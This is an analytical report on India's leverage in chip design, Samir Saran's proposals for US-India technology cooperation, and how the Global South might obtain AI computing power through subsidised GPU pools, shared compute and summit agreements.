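The Takshashila Institution replies that India's strength is in chip design, where it is "already indispensable". Nearly all of the 25 largest fabless companies (which, like Nvidia, design chips but own no factories) have a design centre in India. About a fifth of the world's chip designers are Indian, and some 30,000 engineers in the country work on about 3,000 chips a year. The companies could not replace these engineers quickly, and if India's design offices closed, American chip firms would miss product launches for years.

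That is real leverage, but it is hard to use, and using it would do India too much harm. The foreign companies that employ the engineers own most of the important designs, and the engineers do much of their work with American software, which Washington has already restricted for China. The Indian government has authority over the offices, but it would need legal powers to stop the work. Stopping it would put India's own citizens out of jobs and encourage employers to move. Companies could also shift projects gradually to other countries.

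Recent events also count against the claim that India is indispensable. Having these engineers did not stop the Biden administration from putting India in the second tier, Trump from imposing the 50% tariff, or the first group of countries from signing Pax Silica without it. The engineers may have helped India get invited two months later.

India's strength in chip design could become more valuable if Indian companies owned more of the designs. Its role in the equipment business could also become more valuable if Applied Materials and other companies came to rely on Indian factories for parts they could not easily get elsewhere. Both changes would take many years. For now, the size of India's market is probably its best source of leverage, as Saran recognized in 2020 when he urged the government to keep Chinese companies out of that market.

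### When the trusted partner applies pressure

In his April 2025 remarks, Saran began to offer an answer to American pressure, which is that a demanding partner makes India perform better. He has been more right than wrong about chips so far. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, brought India into Pax Silica, and left India out of the November 2026 licensing rule that covered five other countries.

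On trade, there was much more than a "little bit of transactionalism." The Atlantic Council's *What it will take for the US and India to conclude a trade agreement* (2026) describes how talks repeatedly came close to an agreement, only to be derailed by disputes over tariffs and market access. Those disputes continued in late November 2026, when Deccan Chronicle's *The Flawed Premise of Trump's India Tariffs* (2026) attacked steep American tariffs on friendly countries.

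Observers disagree about how much damage this has done. Lalwani (2026), in *As Rubio Lands in India*, thinks the strategic partnership remains fundamentally sound despite the public quarrels. Pande, in *India US Relations Strategic Review*, thinks India reasonably expected continuity from Trump but did not get it in his first year back in office. The evidence on chips favours Lalwani. But Chawla (2026) argues in *Trump using tariff as truncheon* that India should stop treating each of Trump's outbursts as a passing episode, and a government planning data centres that will run for a decade has to consider that too.

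Saran's rule-of-law standard addresses a narrower danger, that a government will order a supplier to spy on its customers or sabotage their networks. The standard is still somewhat useful for judging that danger, because a tariff on Indian textiles does not make an American chip less secure. But it is incomplete, since the US government can also make American internet companies hand over data.

Saran's standard is little help when a supplier's government cuts off sales or threatens to. The United States met the standard in January 2025, when it limited India's access to chips, and in August, when it punished India for buying Russian oil. Saran could reply that China is worse, and its record of mineral controls would support him. But the comparison only tells India which supplier to prefer. To decide how much to buy from that supplier, India would also need to know how quickly it could find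 a substitute and what the supplier would lose by stopping sales.

Membership of the trusted group does not guarantee access to chips either. Singapore signed Pax Silica in December 2025, two months before India, and is one of the five countries for which Washington added chip licence requirements in November 2026. The assurance against arbitrary withdrawal that Bhandari wants would give India more protection than the declaration does, although a later administration could revoke it. Trump's officials dropped the diffusion rule four months after Biden's had issued it, and although that reversal helped India, a future one might not.

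## How does Saran think the Global South can get the computing power that AI needs?

Most countries in the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific) are worse placed than India to get computing power. In June 2025, high-income countries held 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers, according to the World Bank. This somewhat overstates the gap, because China no longer submits its newest machines to the ranking. But even Brazil, a large middle-income country, has only about 0.2% of the world's computing power, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, a record of a 2025 Internet Governance Forum workshop.

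Saran has outlined an answer, but he does not appear to have published a detailed plan for computing power. In the 2023 article calling for a US-India technology partnership, he also proposed that the two countries invest in digital infrastructure abroad, "particularly in the global south". They could do joint research, manufacture hardware and even pool funds for large investments. They would then offer other countries "a competitive package of technologies", with India acting as a bridge to governments that the US finds harder to reach.

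He does not say what the package would contain, how much it would cost or who would own the equipment. His main example in the article is telecoms. He never mentions AI or compute, although ChatGPT had been out for more than six months by then.

The idea could also apply to computing power. A government that can choose between a Chinese data centre and an Indian-American one is harder to pressure than a government with only one offer. But the Indian-American centre would run on American chips, which Washington could still withhold. Saran also expects much of the money to come from private investors, who have little reason to build where few customers can pay.

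The US government has since taken up the selling part of this idea. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, American officials presented American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" capabilities, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). India and the United States also signed an AI partnership there, alongside Pax Silica. Sharma's *How the United States and India Can Overcome the Sovereign Compute Trap* lists commitments including joint data centres and cooperation on advanced compute, but no fund for third countries.

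Saran's later statements add little. The Observer Research Foundation lists his commentary of 24 December 2025, *Beyond Chips, Data Centres Lies India's AI Opportunity*. The title suggests that he expects India to gain more from using AI than from owning the hardware, though an editor may have written it. No statement by him about compute at the summit has surfaced.

### What ORF's events proposed

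ORF has done more work on the subject than Saran, its president. It held 22 events between August 2025 and January 2026, ahead of the summit, and *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) collects the results. Sarma co-wrote *GeoTechnoGraphy* with Saran, but the report does not name Saran and he did not write a foreword. Many of its ideas came from participants, so they are not necessarily ORF's settled views either. The Reliance Foundation, which shares its name with ORF's largest donor, was a partner in two of the events.

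The most ambitious proposal came from a roundtable in Cairo, which ORF ran with the Egyptian Centre for Economic Studies. Participants wanted a Global AI Infrastructure Fund to stop rich countries and established companies from monopolising compute and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. The report does not give the fund's size, name its contributors or include it in the seven recommendations. Participants also imagined a Middle Eastern and North African alliance that would combine the region's energy, talent, data and industry.

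Those recommendations are more modest. One is for governments to plan data centres together with energy and water supplies. Another is for "tech middle powers" such as India, Brazil and South Africa to form coalitions with other developing countries, because the United States tends to control advanced computing and China largely controls critical minerals. Here ORF's authors treat American power as a possible threat to poorer countries, which Saran did not do in 2023.

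A third recommendation is for India to become the world's "use-case capital", the place where people work out what AI is good for, instead of entering "a frontier model race it need not win". Participants at an event in Menlo Park, California, also thought data centres should take priority over chip factories in the near term. These priorities are a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but they assume foreign companies will keep supplying the chips and the best models.

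### India's public GPU pool

Indian officials present the IndiaAI Mission's pool of subsidised GPUs as a model for other countries. The government approves several private providers to supply the chips instead of running one giant data centre, according to Digital Watch's *India’s AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale*. Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies can apply for time on the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill. Nvidia and other foreign companies design the chips.

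A summit session in February described a plan for more than 38,000 GPUs in the pool, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), but Sharma, writing after the summit, says capacity has passed 58,000.

Indian officials have given the subsidised price as about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) per GPU-hour. Speakers at another summit session put it at a third of world prices, according to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. A 40% subsidy alone would not lower the price that much, so if the comparison is fair, the providers' low bids must account for more of the discount than the subsidy does.

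At 65 rupees, a modest training run is cheap. Take a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained on a trillion tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² calculations

An Nvidia H100 working at about 40% of its top speed does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so the run would need about 29,000 GPU-hours, or five days on 256 chips. At 65 rupees an hour per GPU, it would cost about 1.9 million rupees ($21,000). At three times that rate, it would cost about $63,000. The 65 rupees is an average, so an H100 may cost more, and failed runs and experiments can multiply the bill. Even so, a university department could afford it.

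It would be hard to train a model near the frontier on the pool. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. That would cost about 2 billion rupees, or $22 million, at the Indian price and occupy 38,000 GPUs for 34 days, even if all were H100s and nobody else needed them. The leading models of 2026 have almost certainly needed far more computing power.

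Cheap GPUs have not been enough to create demand. In October 2026, Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* found that India was building compute faster than it could use it, and that domestic capacity was "severely underutilized at home, despite subsidized rates". This finding covers both the public pool and the private data centres drawn to India by a 20-year tax holiday and state concessions on land and power. Yet panellists at the February summit had complained of compute shortages. Both accounts could be right if the idle chips are older or scattered in small clusters, while companies training large models need thousands of new ones in one place.

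Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame the government for backing selected companies without building the industry around them. Bhandari (2026) likewise thinks India's semiconductor mission "quietly outperformed" its AI mission. If they are right, a poorer country that copied the pool might pay for GPUs that few of its companies were ready to use.

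### What the summit agreed on sharing compute

Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian civil servant, chaired the summit's working group on democratising AI resources, according to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026). He presented a working report on opening up computing resources, which included the idea of pooling demand across countries, according to Devdiscourse's *India AI Summit Launches Report to Democratise Compute for Global South*. He also outlined Maitri, a platform through which countries could share access to compute. Maitri was only a proposal in February, and it is unclear whether anyone has built it.

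Eighty-eight countries signed up to frameworks for "interoperable, sovereign AI" and for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as India's for identity and payments) that works across borders, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026). The United States endorsed the summit's declaration, which Brookings reads as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, nonbinding cooperation. A voluntary agreement gives no country a right to GPUs, and the summit's AI Impact Commons is for sharing experience of using AI rather than for sharing chips. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection, says the Commons could become another well-meant initiative that few people use.

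Most of the visible progress since then has been inside India. Indian companies have taken AI tools to Rwanda, Ethiopia and Kenya, but a health app in Kenya does not give Kenyan researchers anywhere to train a model. Indian providers could rent their idle GPUs to African universities at little extra cost, which would make India the bridge that Saran described in 2023. The American remote-access rule is aimed at Chinese companies, so it would probably not prevent this. The Indian government would have to decide whether its taxpayers should subsidise foreign users.

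Pooled buying is harder. The 2025 workshop took Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, as a model. Gavi pools donors' money and many poor countries' orders, offering manufacturers steady demand in return for low prices. This works partly because an extra dose of vaccine costs little to make. Nvidia can usually sell its entire supply of advanced chips at full price, so a group of poorer countries would have much less bargaining power. Sharing a data centre might work better for them than trying to negotiate a discount.

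### How much control does a country need?

Sovereign AI usually means that a country controls the computing power, data and models its AI depends on. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* reports that nobody at the summit could agree on what "sovereignty" meant. American officials apply the word to systems bought from American companies, while Indian critics want the ability to keep operating if those companies stop selling.

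The critics got a good example in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam, an Indian AI company, had already warned of "technological colonisation", and the restriction lent weight to his warning, according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026). The restriction is also a problem for ORF's "use-case capital", because a country that builds its applications on foreign models can suddenly lose them.

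A local pool gives better protection than that. GPUs already in an Indian data centre would keep running if Washington stopped further sales, and they could run open-weight models, which anyone can download and their makers cannot take back. But the supplier could still refuse replacements, repairs and software updates, so the pool would slowly fall behind, perhaps over four or five years. A pool of imported chips would give India little more than time to find another supplier.

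The economic commentator T.K. Arun thinks even a local chip factory would not be enough. In IMPRI's *Beyond the Data Centre Boom*, he points out that the government of whichever country owns a chip's intellectual property could forbid an Indian factory to supply Indian customers. This is a realistic worry, because Washington already claims authority over some foreign-made chips. Arun wants India to develop advanced chips with its own talent and resources. If that succeeded, it would remove foreign governments' leverage, but China has spent far more on the same goal and still lacks EUV machines. A Carnegie India essay on compute favours "strategic leverage" over "sovereignty moonshots". India would gain such leverage by making others depend on it for something.

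Countries could also reduce the amount of compute they need. Hindustan Times' *Become creators, not just consumers of tech* (2026) reports a disagreement over this approach. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa argues that future growth in AI depends on smaller, specialised models, while Vinod Dham, an engineer known for Intel's Pentium chip, replies that India must master foundation models first. Wadhwa's approach suits a clinic or a school, and the $21,000 run above shows how affordable it is. But developers often make good small models by adapting or imitating large ones, so somebody still has to train the large ones. Sarvam, which received preferential access to the government's GPUs to develop Indian technology, announced in November 2026 that it would also serve open-weight models, several of them Chinese. India would then depend partly on Beijing, though China cannot recall a model that Sarvam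 has already downloaded.

Sharma, writing for ORF's American affiliate, objects to national pools for a different reason. He describes a "sovereign compute trap", in which countries buy chips and build data centres without common standards, and end up with isolated systems that cannot serve a wider market. He says models trained only on restricted local data also lose accuracy over time. He wants American and Indian standards agencies to set up a jointly staffed body and align state-backed clouds with international standards, especially ISO/IEC 42001.

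Sharma is right that a small national market may not repay the investment, and Rhodium's finding of idle capacity fits his warning. But he gives no example of a model that declined in this way. India's pool already uses the same Nvidia chips and software as data centres elsewhere, so incompatible equipment is unlikely to be its main problem. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so following it would not make two computing systems work together. Common standards also would not stop a supplier's government from cutting off sales. Sharma, an American delegate to the international committee on AI standards, acknowledges that Washington's wish to embed its technology abroad conflicts with India's wish to depend on it less.

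For countries much poorer than India, even a modest pool of computing power may be a bad investment. David Grigorian argues in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that indebted governments have little money for AI industrial policy and should focus on helping businesses adopt AI. That leaves their countries exposed to a cut-off, but a government that can barely pay its teachers may reasonably accept the risk.

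Sharing computing power could reduce both its cost and the risk of being cut off. Soumitra Dutta of the Portulans Institute, whose work appears on Bruegel's *Soumitra Dutta* page, proposes that states other than the United States and China share compute and the capacity to govern it. Such a group would still import its chips, but a supplier would lose more customers by cutting it off than by cutting off one small country. Dhanani (2026) writes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that poorer countries also have more sellers to choose from as India, China and the Gulf states expand what they offer. An Indian or Gulf data centre full of Nvidia chips adds a seller without removing Washington's control, so a buyer who wants protection from an American cut-off has to check which company's chips the data centre uses.
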